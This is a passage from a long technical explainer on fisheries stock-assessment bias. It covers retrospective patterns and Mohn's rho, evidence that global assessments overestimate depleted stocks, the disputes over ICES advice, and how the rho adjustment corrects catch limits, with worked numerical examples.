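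The invented stock suggests why they failed. If catches go unrecorded, or if M or q rises, the survey index goes up relative to the population that the model reconstructs from catches. The model uses only catch and survey data, and the three causes look much alike in both.

The data for yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank contain a conflict of this sort. The surveys indicated a fairly steady total death rate, yet the catch divided by survey biomass, a rough measure of fishing pressure, had fallen steeply since 1994. If fishing had eased and natural mortality was constant, the total death rate should have fallen too. Any of three explanations would reconcile the figures. The fleet may have caught more than it reported, natural deaths may have replaced fishing deaths, or the surveys may have begun to catch a larger share of the fish, making the stock look bigger than it was.

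Scientists have proposed both missing catch and rising natural mortality (M) to explain the retrospective pattern in Gulf of Maine cod. Huynh and colleagues modeled three possible histories for the stock. In the first, M stays at 0.2, but the fleet has reported only 44.4% of its catch since 2009. In the second, all the catch figures are correct, and M rises from 0.2 in 1989 to 0.45 in 2007. The third combines a smaller rise in M, to 0.4, with 80% reporting since 2009. All three reduced rho to less than 0.15. A tagging study gives some support to a higher M, but the retrospective pattern alone does not show whether the fleet reported less than half of its catch or all of it.

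Outside evidence, such as tagging results or knowledge of events in the fishery, is more likely to reveal the cause of a retrospective pattern than a model change that makes the pattern disappear. Several causes may also affect the same stock and push its biomass estimates in opposite directions.

### When reviewers question only the bad news

The causes so far lie in the data or the model, but catch advice can also become too optimistic because of how people choose which assessments to recheck. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, compares this with p-hacking, where researchers run many statistical tests and report only the significant results.

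The simulation concerns overfishing limits, the largest catches that would not count as overfishing. US fishery councils set the permitted catch below the estimated limit to allow for uncertainty. They assume that the ratio of the true limit to the estimated limit is lognormally distributed with a median of 1, often with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. With that standard deviation, a council that accepts a 40% chance of exceeding the true limit multiplies the estimated limit by 0.881. For a 45% chance, Satterthwaite gives a multiplier of 0.945 (direct calculation gives 0.939).

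These probabilities are right only if the estimates are unbiased. Satterthwaite simulated two million assessments that were unbiased to begin with. Each assessment's error had two parts. One part was specific to the stock and stayed the same in every repeat assessment. The other came from choices made in that assessment, such as how to weight the data, and the simulation drew a new value for it in each repeat. The simulated reviewers then sent some assessments back to be redone, and the repeats were unbiased as well.

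When reviewers picked assessments at random, nothing changed. When they picked the least accurate ones in both directions, the estimates became slightly more precise and stayed unbiased. When they picked only the ones that erred most on the pessimistic side, the limits became too high overall.

Repeating only selected assessments can bias the overall set of limits, even when no individual estimate is biased. Suppose that all the error comes from choices made in the particular assessment, and that out of 100 limits, 50 are too high and 50 too low. Reviewers send back the 10 that are furthest too low, and the unbiased repeats produce 5 that are too high and 5 too low. The set now has 55 limits that are too high and 45 too low. With the same selective repeats, a buffer meant to leave 45% of permitted catches above the true limit would leave 49.5% above it.

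In Satterthwaite's results, the bias outweighed the whole 45% buffer once reviewers sent back about 10% of assessments, if most of the error was specific to the assessment. If half of the variance was specific to the assessment, reviewers had to send back about 20%. These results assume that reviewers recognise the most pessimistic errors perfectly. Real reviewers have some skill but are not perfect, so the true effect probably lies between this case and random selection. Satterthwaite considers the effect too small to undermine scientific advice in general, but comparable to the difference between a 45% and a 40% buffer.

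Another simulation more closely matches how agencies update assessments. Simulated reviewers compared each new limit with the previous one for the same stock and sent back those that had fallen the most. The bias was similar when the stock had changed little between assessments, because a large drop was then probably due to error. When the stock had changed a lot, a drop was weak evidence of error and the bias was smaller. Long-lived species with frequent assessments are therefore the most exposed to this bias.

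There is some evidence that reviewers behave this way, but not much. In 2013 the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off the US west coast, considered a proposal to accept a simplified type of assessment if its result was favourable but not to declare a stock overfished based on one. A council member later said it was logical to give more attention to pessimistic assessments. Satterthwaite, who sat on the council's scientific committee, also notes that representatives of commercial and recreational fishing held 54 of the 72 appointed seats on US councils in 2022. But unexpectedly favourable results have faced extra scrutiny too, and nobody has counted how often each happens. Two studies that compared repeated assessments of the same stocks found no bias. However, they may have been unable to detect a small one, and every assessment they compared had gone through a similar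 review.

Mohn's rho would not reveal this problem if scientists calculated it from peels, because every peel reruns the model that reviewers finally accepted, not the versions they rejected. Satterthwaite therefore recommends that agencies choose the data and the standards of review before anyone knows the results and apply the same standards to good and bad news, or widen the buffer if they cannot. The Mid-Atlantic council's scientific committee already reopens a recommendation only if new data emerge or someone finds an error in the assessment.

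## How widespread overestimation is across the world's fisheries

Scientists studied Georges Bank yellowtail flounder and Gulf of Maine cod because assessments of both stocks had gone wrong, so these two cases don't show how common such errors are. Finding that out requires comparing old and new estimates for many stocks, including those whose assessments nobody had complained about.

In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues compared older assessments with the latest one for 230 stocks, which include most of the world's largest fisheries. They collected 986 assessments and used the latest for each stock as the standard, which left 756 older ones to check. For each older assessment, they compared its estimate of spawning stock biomass in its final year with the latest assessment's estimate for that same year.

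This measures the historical pattern. Unlike Mohn's rho, the averages use logarithms of the ratios, so doublings and halvings cancel exactly.

Most of the results concern B/Bmax, a stock's biomass divided by the highest biomass in its record. Managers would rather know how biomass compares with that of an unfished stock, but few assessments report the unfished level. For the 38 stocks that had both figures, the recorded maximum was on average about 6% higher than the unfished level. Edgar and colleagues call a stock overfished if B/Bmax is below 0.4 and collapsed if it is below 0.1.

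### Large revisions and a smaller drift

Compared with the latest values, the older assessments overestimated B/Bmax for 152 stocks and underestimated it for 77. If both directions were equally likely and the stocks were independent, the probability of at least 152 overestimates would be less than one in a million. The stocks are not fully independent, since many share an agency, a type of model or a warming sea, but the imbalance is still hard to attribute to chance.

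The average overestimate was 11.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Nearly all of it came from the biomass estimates, which were 9.8% too high, and very little from the recorded maximum.

Individual revisions were much larger than this average. Biomass estimates for the same year changed by a factor of 1.40 on average between assessments. Within a single assessment, biomass changed by a factor of 1.12 from one year to the next, so redoing the assessment typically changed the estimate more than a year of births, deaths and fishing did. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, the factor between consecutive assessments was 1.49, far outside the individual models' uncertainty estimates.

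Half of the older estimates of B/Bmax were between 0.90 and 1.32 times the latest value, but 17% were more than 1.5 times that value and 8.5% were more than double it. With this much scatter, a smaller study could easily miss an average drift of 11.5%, and the two studies that Satterthwaite cited may have done so.

### The direction depends on the state of the stock

Edgar and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see which stocks had the largest bias. Bias depended most strongly on the combination of the stock's condition and the number of years between the old assessment and the latest one. After 14 years, estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for sustainable stocks had risen by 23%.

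The first of these figures applies to a stock at 10% of its recorded maximum and the second to a stock at its maximum, which are the two ends of the fitted range. Most stocks fall between them and have smaller expected revisions.

The effect remained statistically significant when Edgar and colleagues reran the analysis without the data after 2010. They also found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones. Bias was higher where the sea was warming quickly and lower where an assessment had a long run of data, but neither result was significant without the later years, which they attribute to the smaller sample. Bias in B/Bmax rose with market value among collapsed stocks but fell with it among sustainable ones.

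So the assessments tended to make stocks look more stable than they later turned out to be, in both directions. Edgar and colleagues suspect technical faults or confirmation bias, in which modellers prefer settings that give the result they expect. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) blame models that overestimate how productive depleted stocks are. That would explain the overestimates for depleted stocks, but not why estimates for healthy stocks rose.

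### Phantom recoveries

For overfished stocks, the overestimation was mainly in the final year of each assessment and much smaller in earlier years. This error changes the apparent trend as well as the level. For example, a hypothetical stock that stayed at 0.20 of its maximum every year would appear to grow in the final year.

| Assessment with data up to | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
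| 2018 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | – | – |
| 2020 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The 2018 assessment shows a stock that has grown by 30% in two years. The 2020 assessment removes that growth but shows the same growth over the following two years. Edgar and colleagues call this a phantom recovery. In the older assessments of the 93 overfished stocks, estimated stock size rose on average over the final two years, but the latest assessments no longer show that rise. Managers who relied on the older assessments would have thought that the stocks were larger than they were and that current limits were already rebuilding them.

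### Thirteen collapsed stocks or twenty-four

By the latest assessments, 13 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, but Edgar and colleagues estimate that the true number is nearer 24. They used each stock's past bias to estimate how its latest value would look with ten years of hindsight, assuming that the bias will continue. This adjustment raised the number of stocks below 0.2, where reproduction is likely to suffer, from 41 to 53.

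Part of this increase could arise even if the adjustments were random. There are 13 stocks below 0.1 and 28 between 0.1 and 0.2. If random adjustments moved a quarter of each group across the 0.1 line, seven stocks would drop below it and about three would rise above, so the count below 0.1 would rise from 13 to about 17 without any bias. The figure of 24 is best read as illustrating the effect of continued bias.

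Froese and Pauly give a more alarming version, writing that 29% of the stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classes as maximally sustainably fished are actually overfished. In the original paper, 29% is the increase from 41 stocks to 53. The 12 additional stocks are about 5% of the sample, and the paper uses a different threshold from the FAO's.

### How sorting the stocks can create bias

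The contrast between overfished and sustainable stocks has a statistical weakness, because the latest assessment is used both to judge old estimates and to sort the stocks. Suppose 100 stocks are all truly at 0.40, and every assessment, old or new, gives either 0.30 or 0.50 with equal probability. About 50 stocks have a latest value of 0.30. Their older estimates average 0.40, which looks a third too high. The other stocks have a latest value of 0.50, so the same average of 0.40 looks a fifth too low. The depleted group therefore seems overestimated and the healthy group underestimated, even though the assessments are unbiased.

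Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It cannot explain the overall drift, because the errors cancel across all 100 stocks. The count of 152 against 77 does not depend on sorting either.

A rough calculation shows how much of the contrast it could explain. If the errors are lognormal, sorting alone makes a stock look overestimated by this factor:

(average status / stock's latest status)^s

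Here s is the share of the variance among the latest estimates, on a log scale, that comes from errors the older assessments did not have. The average status in 2017 was 0.47. For a stock at 0.10, an s of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.17. A factor of 2 requires an s of about 0.45, which would mean that these errors make up nearly half of the variation among stocks that range from collapsed to record highs. Most revisions in the sample look too small for that, though revisions over 14 years may be larger. Sorting probably explains only some of the contrast.

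As a check, Edgar and colleagues identified the overfished stocks by their status five years before the final assessment year, and the results changed little. This helps with errors that affect only the final year, which is the noisiest, but some errors affect the whole series. If an assessment puts the historical peak too high, for example, B/Bmax is too low in every later year, and the stock will probably be classified as overfished whichever year is used. The check therefore addresses only part of the objection as long as the status comes from the latest assessment.

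A stronger test would sort stocks by the average of the old and latest estimates, so that both influence the grouping equally. Other researchers could run this test because the data and code are public.

Overestimation may also contribute to a stock's poor condition. If managers allow too much fishing because an estimate is too high, the stock is more likely to end up in the overfished group. The link between bias and status would then be real but less useful for prediction, because nobody knew at the time of the old assessment which stocks would later be overfished.

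### The latest assessment is still an estimate

Edgar and colleagues argue that the latest assessment should be the most accurate on average, because it uses the longest data series and the most knowledge about how to build the model. This is generally reasonable, but it fails in some cases, such as when under-reporting of catches is growing. In those cases, a recovery that later assessments no longer show could have been real.

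The 11.5% is therefore an average revision, which may differ from the average error. Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2024) argue in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* for validating the models behind such estimates. One way is to check a model's predictions against observations, such as the next survey catch.

Brooks and Deroba warned in 2015 against using the output of assessment models as data. They described studies that overlooked features of the original model and reached contradictory conclusions about ecosystems, or found links between the environment and fish stocks that later disappeared. The American Fisheries Society speaker page *Elizabeth Brooks, PhD* lists a talk on the subject titled *When "Data" Are Not Data*.

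This warning matters most for the finding about warming seas, which relates model output to an environmental variable and was not significant without the later data. It matters less for the count of overestimates and underestimates, which measures how agencies revised their own published figures, whatever the true biomass was.

The sample also limits how far the results apply to the world's fisheries. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that the 230 stocks are unusually well documented and well managed. Many other stocks have no formal assessment, so there is no estimate to revise. Since assessments with longer data series had less bias, revisions might be larger for poorly studied stocks, but this sample is not enough to establish that.

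### The dispute over advice in Europe

Some fisheries scientists thought the recommendations of Edgar and colleagues came late. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington, whose work on recovering stocks Edgar and colleagues question, said that many of the recommended measures are already in place. His comments, published by the fishing industry news service Saving Seafood (2024), address the remedies but do not dispute the size of the revisions.

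A sharper dispute over ICES advice followed in 2025. In May, Froese and others accused European fisheries management of systemic failure in an article in *Science*. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), a press release from the Kiel institute where Froese works, presents their case for setting quotas independently of national interests. FishSec's *"Best available" is not good enough* (2025), a briefing from 29 organisations, quotes the article's complaint about "the regular overprediction of latest biomass in ICES assessments". It lists Celtic Sea cod and Irish Sea whiting as depleted stocks whose forecast growth repeatedly did not occur, and adds western Baltic cod from the article.

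Lordan and others replied for ICES in a July letter to *Science*. In August, three scientists at the Thünen Institute, a German federal research body, published a longer rebuttal, *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, 2025). They report that forecasts of spawning biomass for 63 ICES stocks differed by an average of 3% from the values found a year later. They also say that ICES has corrected for systematic deviations since 2020, and that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set quotas for western Baltic cod below the scientific advice, before closing the targeted fishery.

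The 3% is evidence against a large general bias in short-term forecasts, but if it is an average of positive and negative deviations, it could hide large errors that cancel out. It also covers only one year of hindsight, and later revisions can be much larger. The 2021 forecast of Celtic Sea whiting biomass in 2022 was 3% above the 2023 estimate for that year, but by 2025 the estimate for 2022 had dropped a further 44%.

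Zimmermann and colleagues concede to the other side that stock models for the Baltic tend to be too optimistic. They attribute this to warming, excess nutrients and spreading areas of low oxygen, which change faster than models based on past conditions can follow, and they reject any suggestion that scientists did it on purpose. According to the European Parliament's summary of a study on the region (2025), four of the seven stocks under the Baltic management plan are far below the level below which reproduction suffers.

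The two sides also disagree about how well the corrections work. FishSec says ICES is slow to review failing models, especially for stocks of low commercial importance, and still bases advice on some models with a known retrospective bias.

Catch advice can also be too high even when the biomass estimate is right. ICES sets most of its target fishing rates with a simulation that leaves out the delay between collecting data and setting a catch limit. In *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation for four stocks with a tool that includes the delay. For three of them, fishing at the ICES target carried more than the permitted 5% risk of pushing the stock below its danger level. Four stocks are too few to show how common the problem is, but too high a target rate would add to the effect of any biomass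 overestimate.

Assessments could repeatedly overestimate a few depleted stocks even though the average error across 63 European stocks is near zero. The global data also suggest that depleted stocks tend to be overestimated, even if sorting the stocks exaggerates the contrast with healthy ones. Underestimating a healthy stock means the fleet loses some catch it could safely have taken, but managers who rely on an overestimate of a depleted stock may delay cutting catches while few fish are left to rebuild it.

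## How overestimated biomass raises catch limits, and the rho adjustment

When a manager sets a catch limit from an overestimated stock, the next assessment may not reveal the mistake. Legault's working group at Woods Hole showed why by following an imaginary species through two assessments.

### How overfishing can look like success

In 2001 scientists assess the stock with data up to 2000 and overestimate its size. Managers need a limit for 2002, so the scientists project the stock forward. They start from the overestimate and subtract the expected 2001 catch, so their forecast for 2002 is also too high. Managers then apply the target fishing rate to that forecast and set the catch limit too high.

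The next assessment, in 2003, uses data up to 2002. If the surveys are accurate, they should show fewer fish than the forecast. But the fault that inflated the first terminal estimate is still present and can inflate the new one by as much, making it match the forecast. Because the fleet caught exactly its limit, dividing the catch by the inflated stock estimate gives the target rate. The scientists conclude that the 2001 advice was sound, although the fleet took too many fish.

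The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The true stock is 100,000 tonnes in both years, managers want the fleet to catch 20% of it, and every new terminal estimate is 25% too high.

| Assessment | Stock in 2001 | Stock in 2002 | Share caught in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 125 | 125 (forecast) | 20% (planned) |
| 2003 | 110 | 125 | 20% |
| 2005 | 104 | 110 | 23% |
| True value | 100 | 100 | 25% |

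The 2003 assessment lowers the biomass estimate for 2001, but managers base the next catch limit on the estimate for 2002, the latest year, when the fleet seems to have met its target. By the time a later assessment lowers the 2002 estimate, managers have set more limits in the same way. Legault describes a cycle in which every assessment shows the stock in good condition while overfishing continues. The stock stays smaller than managers intend, and the fleet catches less in the long run.

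Under many control rules, the percentage error in the catch limit is larger than the error in biomass. Under the ICES rule, the advised fishing mortality (F) falls in proportion to spawning stock biomass (SSB) once SSB is below the trigger. If scientists overestimate SSB by 25% in that range, the advised F is 25% too high, and managers apply it to a biomass estimate that is also 25% too high. The catch limit is then about 56% too high, since 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56.

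Managers who set fishing effort relative to its current level have a similar problem. Suppose the true F is 0.5, the estimate is 0.4 and the target is 0.2. Halving effort would appear to meet the target, but it would lower the true F only to 0.25.

### What happened in New England

New England's groundfish are cod, haddock, flounders and other species that live near the seabed. Fourteen of the region's 20 managed stocks were under rebuilding plans in 2003, and managers expected most of them to recover by 2014. Nine had not recovered by then, and eight of those were still overfished.

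Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish and its impact*, compared target catches and fishing mortality for 2004 to 2014 with actual catches and with the fishing mortality estimated in the latest accepted assessments. The fleet had mostly kept to its limits, with catches averaging 29% below target, but fishing mortality averaged two and a half times its target. Average catches exceeded the target for only two of 14 stocks, while average fishing mortality exceeded its target for ten.

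| Stock | Catch ÷ target | F ÷ target | Average error in terminal biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Bank yellowtail flounder | 0.70 | 5.37 | +213% |
| Gulf of Maine cod (constant natural mortality) | 0.82 | 4.78 | +101% |
| Witch flounder | 0.60 | 3.58 | +149% |
| American plaice | 0.53 | 1.04 | +59% |
| Pollock | 0.51 | 0.47 | −30% |
| Gulf of Maine haddock | 1.36 | 0.78 | −34% |

The plaice fleet stayed close to its target fishing rate only because it took about half of its target catch. Scientists had underestimated the haddock stock, so the haddock fleet fished below its target rate even though it took 36% more than its target catch.

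Across all stocks, estimates of terminal biomass were 64% too high on average, and scientists overestimated it 71% of the time. Wiedenmann and Jensen used the corrected figure where an assessment had adjusted its terminal estimate for a retrospective pattern, so the average error was large even with the corrections scientists were making at the time.

Wrong assumptions about young fish, body weights, the ages that the gear catches, or catches in the years before the limit applies can also cause errors in a catch forecast. To compare the sources of error, Wiedenmann and Jensen reran the official projections for nine stocks, updating one input at a time. The number of fish at the start of the projection was the largest source of error in 73% of cases. For Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, the projections from the 2005 assessment gave catches more than eight times as large as the target rate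 allowed. When only the starting numbers were updated, the projected catches were 13% too large.

Errors can also offset each other. For winter flounder off southern New England, the projections from the 2008 assessment were only 6% too high, because they began with too few fish and then added too many young ones. Updating the starting numbers alone made the projected catch almost twice what it should have been. So correcting an error in a biomass estimate can make a catch limit less accurate if another error was offsetting it.

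Brooks and Legault (2016), in *Retrospective forecasting*, peeled one to seven years of data from the assessments of 12 groundfish stocks, projected each shortened assessment forward and compared the results with the full assessment. Most of the bias again came from the estimated number of fish at each age at the start of the projection. Recruitment mattered more beyond three years, when fish generated by the projection began to dominate the population. The projections generally overestimated both SSB and catch, and the error in catch was nearly always larger.

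Brooks and Legault took all their peels from a single round of assessments in 2008, so they measured the within-model pattern. Wiedenmann and Jensen measured the historical pattern, because they used the projections that managers had relied on. They also note that later assessments have drastically changed many of the 2008 estimates that Brooks and Legault used as their standard.

Wiedenmann and Jensen calculated overfishing from the latest assessments, which may also be revised. Many of these had strong retrospective patterns, so the overfishing may have been worse than the two calculated. But some simpler models of Georges Bank yellowtail flounder estimated biomass two to six times higher than the age-structured assessments did. If those models were right, the old assessments had underestimated the stock. Wiedenmann and Jensen think this unlikely, because biomass calculated directly from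 survey catches is closer to the age-structured estimates.

The fleet did not catch its full allowance, which may have prevented greater damage. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented*, studied stocks whose target catches had exceeded the level that defines overfishing. They found that many of these stocks would have collapsed if the fleet had caught the whole target.

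### Why a margin for uncertainty is not enough

The usual precaution is to set the limit below the central estimate, by a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. This works for random error but can fail against bias, because scientists calculate the uncertainty assuming the model is right.

Suppose the true biomass is 100, the estimate is 125, and the estimate has a coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) of 10%. A cautious manager uses the 5th percentile, which is about 106 if the errors are lognormal. A 20% harvest rate then gives a catch limit of 21.2, but applied to the true biomass it would give 20. The manager believes the chance of taking too much is 5%. If repeated assessments scattered around 125 in the same way, the real chance would be about 72%.

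The next table keeps the estimate at 125 and changes only its precision.

| Coefficient of variation | 5th percentile | Catch at a 20% harvest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 115 | 23.0 |
| 10% | 106 | 21.2 |
| 20% | 90 | 18.0 |

The most precise estimate gives the worst catch limit because the margin shrinks as precision improves. More surveys would not help the manager in this example if they only narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

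Fixed margins can also fail. The US councils' multiplier of 0.881, from the section on causes, would reduce 125 only to 110. A manager who aims for 75% of F_MSY, the fishing mortality that gives the highest long-term yield, can overestimate biomass by up to one-third without exceeding F_MSY. With New England's average overestimate of 64%, the actual fishing rate would be about 23% above F_MSY.

Dividing 125 by 1.25 gives 100 and removes the bias directly. The manager still needs a margin for random error, and using the 5th percentile of the corrected estimate, about 85, gives a catch of 17. Rho gives a specific size for the correction, whereas in 2007 an ICES working group on assessment methods recommended precautionary management for stocks with a retrospective pattern but, according to Legault, could not say how precautionary it should be.

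### Dividing by one plus rho

A rho of 0.25 means that the peels' terminal estimates were on average 1.25 times the full model's. The rho adjustment assumes that the current terminal estimate is too high by the same factor:

adjusted estimate = terminal estimate / (1 + ρ)

The same formula works for F, where the dangerous rho is negative. If rho for F is −0.20, an estimate of 0.32 becomes 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40.

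According to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, when the Northeast Fisheries Science Center considers a rho adjustment necessary, it judges a stock's status after dividing terminal SSB and terminal F by one plus their own rho values. Suppose a stock has a target SSB of 100 and counts as overfished below 50. An SSB estimate of 60 with a rho of 0.25 becomes 48, so the stock is now classed as overfished. If the limit for F is 0.35, an F estimate of 0.32 with a rho of -0.20 becomes 0.40, which means overfishing is also taking place.

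Catch forecasts start from the number of fish at each age in the year after the terminal year, and the center adjusts these numbers. It either divides them all by one plus the rho for SSB or uses a separate rho for each age. Suppose a stock has 50 million two-year-olds and 20 million older fish. With a single rho of 0.25, the projection starts from 40 million and 16 million. If rho is zero for the two-year-olds and 0.40 for the older fish, it starts from 50 million and about 14 million, and the forecast for later years is more optimistic. Separate values can account for an error that affects only some ages, but they are probably noisier for the youngest fish, because there is less evidence about them.

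In the 2015 New England groundfish assessment updates, scientists applied the rho adjustment to seven stocks, up from two in the previous assessments (ASMFC 2025). Those counts exclude Georges Bank cod. Its previous assessment included an adjustment, but its model did not pass review in 2015.

### Five questions before correcting

Agencies disagree about when a retrospective pattern is bad enough to correct. The center's guidelines and those of ICES had given opposite advice, so the commission had a working group draft a decision tree of five questions for assessors.

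1. Is rho outside its bounds, and is the adjusted value outside the 90% confidence interval of the unadjusted one? If both are true, the pattern is major and assessors apply the adjustment.
2. Are most of the recent peels outside the current assessment's confidence interval, or is the terminal estimate from the previous assessment outside it? "Most" means two of the last three peels for short-lived species and three of the last five for long-lived ones. If neither part of the first question was true and the answer here is also no, the pattern is minor and assessors leave the estimate alone.
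3. Is the error in the dangerous direction, with a positive rho for biomass or a negative one for F? If not, an adjustment may be unnecessary.
4. Do the biology of the species, the fishery or the history of its management give further reason for concern? If not, the commission still recommends an adjustment, but assessors may decide against it if they explain why.
5. Would the adjustment change the stock's official status in a way that other evidence contradicts? If not, assessors apply it.

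The fourth question needs the most judgment. The commission suggests checking whether the stock has moved out of the survey area, whether fishing effort has changed in ways the model misses, whether past management has been cautious or risky, and whether the pattern is likely to continue. Evidence of missing catch, or of a change in natural mortality or survey catchability, makes the pattern more likely to continue and strengthens the case for adjusting.

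The commission worked through the tree for the two species described in the section on Mohn's rho. For the long-lived Species A, the answer to both parts of the first question was no. All five peels were within the confidence interval, but the terminal SSB from the previous full assessment was just outside it, so the assessors continued. The error was in the dangerous direction, an overestimate of biomass, but they found no further reason for concern. The fishery takes mainly older fish, whose numbers the model estimates better, and the forecasts already allow for several years of poor recruitment. An adjustment would not have changed the stock's status. The tree leads to a recommendation to adjust, but the assessors make the decision.

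For the short-lived Species B, rho was within the bounds but the adjusted value was outside the confidence interval. Guidelines can conflict in such cases, since an agency that checks only rho would leave the estimate alone and one that checks only the interval would correct it. All three recent SSB peels were inside the interval, and the retrospective pattern was again in the dangerous direction.

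The answer to the tree's fourth question led to the recommendation to apply the rho adjustment. The latest assessment showed exceptionally high numbers of young fish in two years just before the terminal year. The previous full assessment had ended the same way, and later data had reduced those estimates. The fishery takes mainly fish aged two to four, so quotas for the next three years would depend heavily on young fish whose numbers were in doubt. The adjustment would not have changed the stock's status.

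The third question treats the two directions of error differently, which is reasonable if overfishing does more harm than a lost catch. It matters only when the first question has not already decided the outcome. A major pattern leads to an adjustment in either direction, so a stock with a rho of −0.30 for SSB would have its estimate raised by 43%. In less clear cases, the tree makes downward corrections more likely than upward ones, including some for patterns that arose by chance. This makes catch limits slightly too low on average, a bias in the opposite direction to that of the reviewers in Satterthwaite's simulation, who questioned only pessimistic assessments.

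### ICES and its workshop on biased assessments

ICES faced the same question in Europe. It acknowledged in its *Call for participants to workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments* (2019) that later data consistently raised or lowered the estimates in a number of its assessments. The workshop, WKFORBIAS, met in Woods Hole. Its tasks included measuring how common the problem was, sorting the possible causes, testing rho and describing ways to correct the estimates.

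ICES's *Report from the Annual Meeting of Expert Group Chairs* (2020) gives the workshop's draft conclusions. More than 20% of stocks in the two categories for which ICES has the best assessments showed a retrospective pattern. Rho, together with other checks, was useful for finding these patterns. The workshop had not found a general solution but had begun to develop a checklist and a decision tree.

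At their meeting, the chairs turned this into a procedure for 2020. Assessment groups were to keep calculating rho for all stocks in the two categories and to plot the SSB peels against the confidence bounds of the current assessment, much as the second question of the Atlantic States tree requires. They were also to use the workshop's decision tree so that similar patterns would be handled consistently across groups. The chairs wanted a way to follow up the remaining recommendations, possibly through a new expert group.

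Zimmermann et al. and FishSec disagree about how well ICES has corrected its advice since then. Attaching a warning to an assessment does little on its own. ICES attached one to its 2023 assessment of Celtic Sea whiting, but two years later it still had to cut its estimate of 2022 biomass by almost half.

### How well the adjustment performs in tests

Brooks and Legault tried several adjustment factors on their projections, but the remaining bias was too large to ignore. This may be partly because rho includes recent peels whose estimates have not yet been fully revised.

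Wiedenmann and Jensen tested whether rho predicts the error in the published estimate for a particular stock. They compared each assessment's rho with the difference between its unadjusted terminal biomass and the latest estimate for that year. Rho explained about 3% of the variation in that difference, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The coefficient of variation explained even less.

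The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod had a rho of only 0.2, but its terminal biomass was 3.93 times the latest estimate. Dividing by 1.2 would still have left it at more than three times that estimate. The 2002 assessment of yellowtail flounder off southern New England and the mid-Atlantic had a rho of 1.02, but its terminal biomass was only 22% above the latest estimate. Dividing by 2.02 would have put it about 40% below.

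The peels available in 2008 could not have contained the information that mattered most for the cod, so a rho calculated from them could not anticipate the later corrections. The 2008 assessment estimated that the fish born in 2005 had numbered almost 24 million at age one, and the 2012 assessment lowered that estimate to 9 million. By then, scientists had also revised the catches, fish weights and survey indices, which lowered the biomass estimates for 1993 to 2005 by 17% to 37%.

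Simulation studies differ on how informative rho is. Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues, who proposed the usual bounds, found no relationship between rho and the true error in terminal biomass across many types of fish and fault. Miller and Legault found that rho could indicate the error fairly well, but they simulated only one stock and one cause, a change in natural mortality. They also found that testing rho before adjusting did not help, which is some evidence against elaborate decision rules, though the Atlantic States tree uses more information than their test did.

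An adjustment can still be worthwhile if rho usually has the right sign. Wiedenmann and Jensen found that overestimates generally occurred where rho was positive, even though the size of rho was a poor guide to the size of the overestimate.

Deroba examined the consequences for the fishery in a 2014 simulation study. An earlier conference summary, *Evaluating the Consequences of Adjusting Stock Assessment Estimates of Abundance*, compares managers who divide terminal abundance by one plus rho with managers who ignore the pattern. When later data lowered the estimates, the adjustment reduced long-term catch only a little relative to the gain in fish abundance, even if the later estimates were no closer to the real stock. Managers who ignored the pattern had higher quotas in the short term than those who adjusted, but if the later estimates were closer to the truth, they lost long-term catch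 and an even larger share of the stock.

Deroba concludes that the choice depends partly on how much managers value catches now relative to abundance later. Together, the tests support using the adjustment by default for stocks whose biomass estimates are persistently revised downward, but they give little reason to trust the exact figure it produces.

### If the pattern stops or turns round

The adjustment assumes that the next revision will resemble past ones. Legault warns that if the pattern disappears or changes direction, the adjusted advice will be worse than the original. Suppose a stock with a rho of 0.25 is now underestimated at 80 when its true biomass is 100. The adjustment lowers the estimate to 64. At a harvest rate of 20%, the catch limit is then 12.8, compared with 16 from the unadjusted estimate and 20 from the true biomass.

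Such reversals have happened, as with summer flounder and Georges Bank cod, and they are likely after a one-off disturbance. A pattern caused by a lasting change in catchability or natural mortality is safer to extrapolate. Rho also responds slowly because it averages five or seven peels. It stays positive for a while after the errors turn negative, and it understates a pattern that is getting worse.

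### If later estimates are further from the truth

The adjustment also assumes that later estimates are more accurate. This assumption is wrong for the invented stock from the section on causes when natural mortality doubles and the model keeps the old value. The first estimate of 100 is correct, but later data reduce it to 67. An adjustment based on that revision would make the catch limit a third too low for the chosen harvest rate.

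When a fleet under-reports its catch, the rho adjustment can make the biomass estimate less accurate but still bring the real catch to the target. Suppose the true stock is again 100 and the target harvest rate is 20%, but the fleet now reports only half its catch. The terminal estimate is 75, and later data lower it to 50, so rho is 0.5. Dividing 75 by 1.5 gives 50, which is further from the true stock. Without the adjustment, the catch limit is 15, and the fleet really catches 30 because it takes twice what it reports. With the adjustment, the limit is 10 and the real catch is 20, which is the target of 20% of the true stock.

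In this example, the adjustment makes the biomass estimate less accurate but improves the outcome, because the lower limit offsets the unreported catch. The improvement depends on under-reporting continuing at the same rate. If inspectors stopped it, the adjusted limit would allow only half the intended catch.

### What over-correction costs

A simple logistic growth model shows how the two possible mistakes compare. If the fleet fishes at x times F_MSY every year, the long-term catch is x(2 − x) times its maximum, and the stock is (2 − x) times the size that produces that maximum. Managers who correct an accurate estimate fish at 1/(1 + ρ) times F_MSY. Those who don't correct an estimate that is too high by a factor of 1 + ρ fish at (1 + ρ) times F_MSY.

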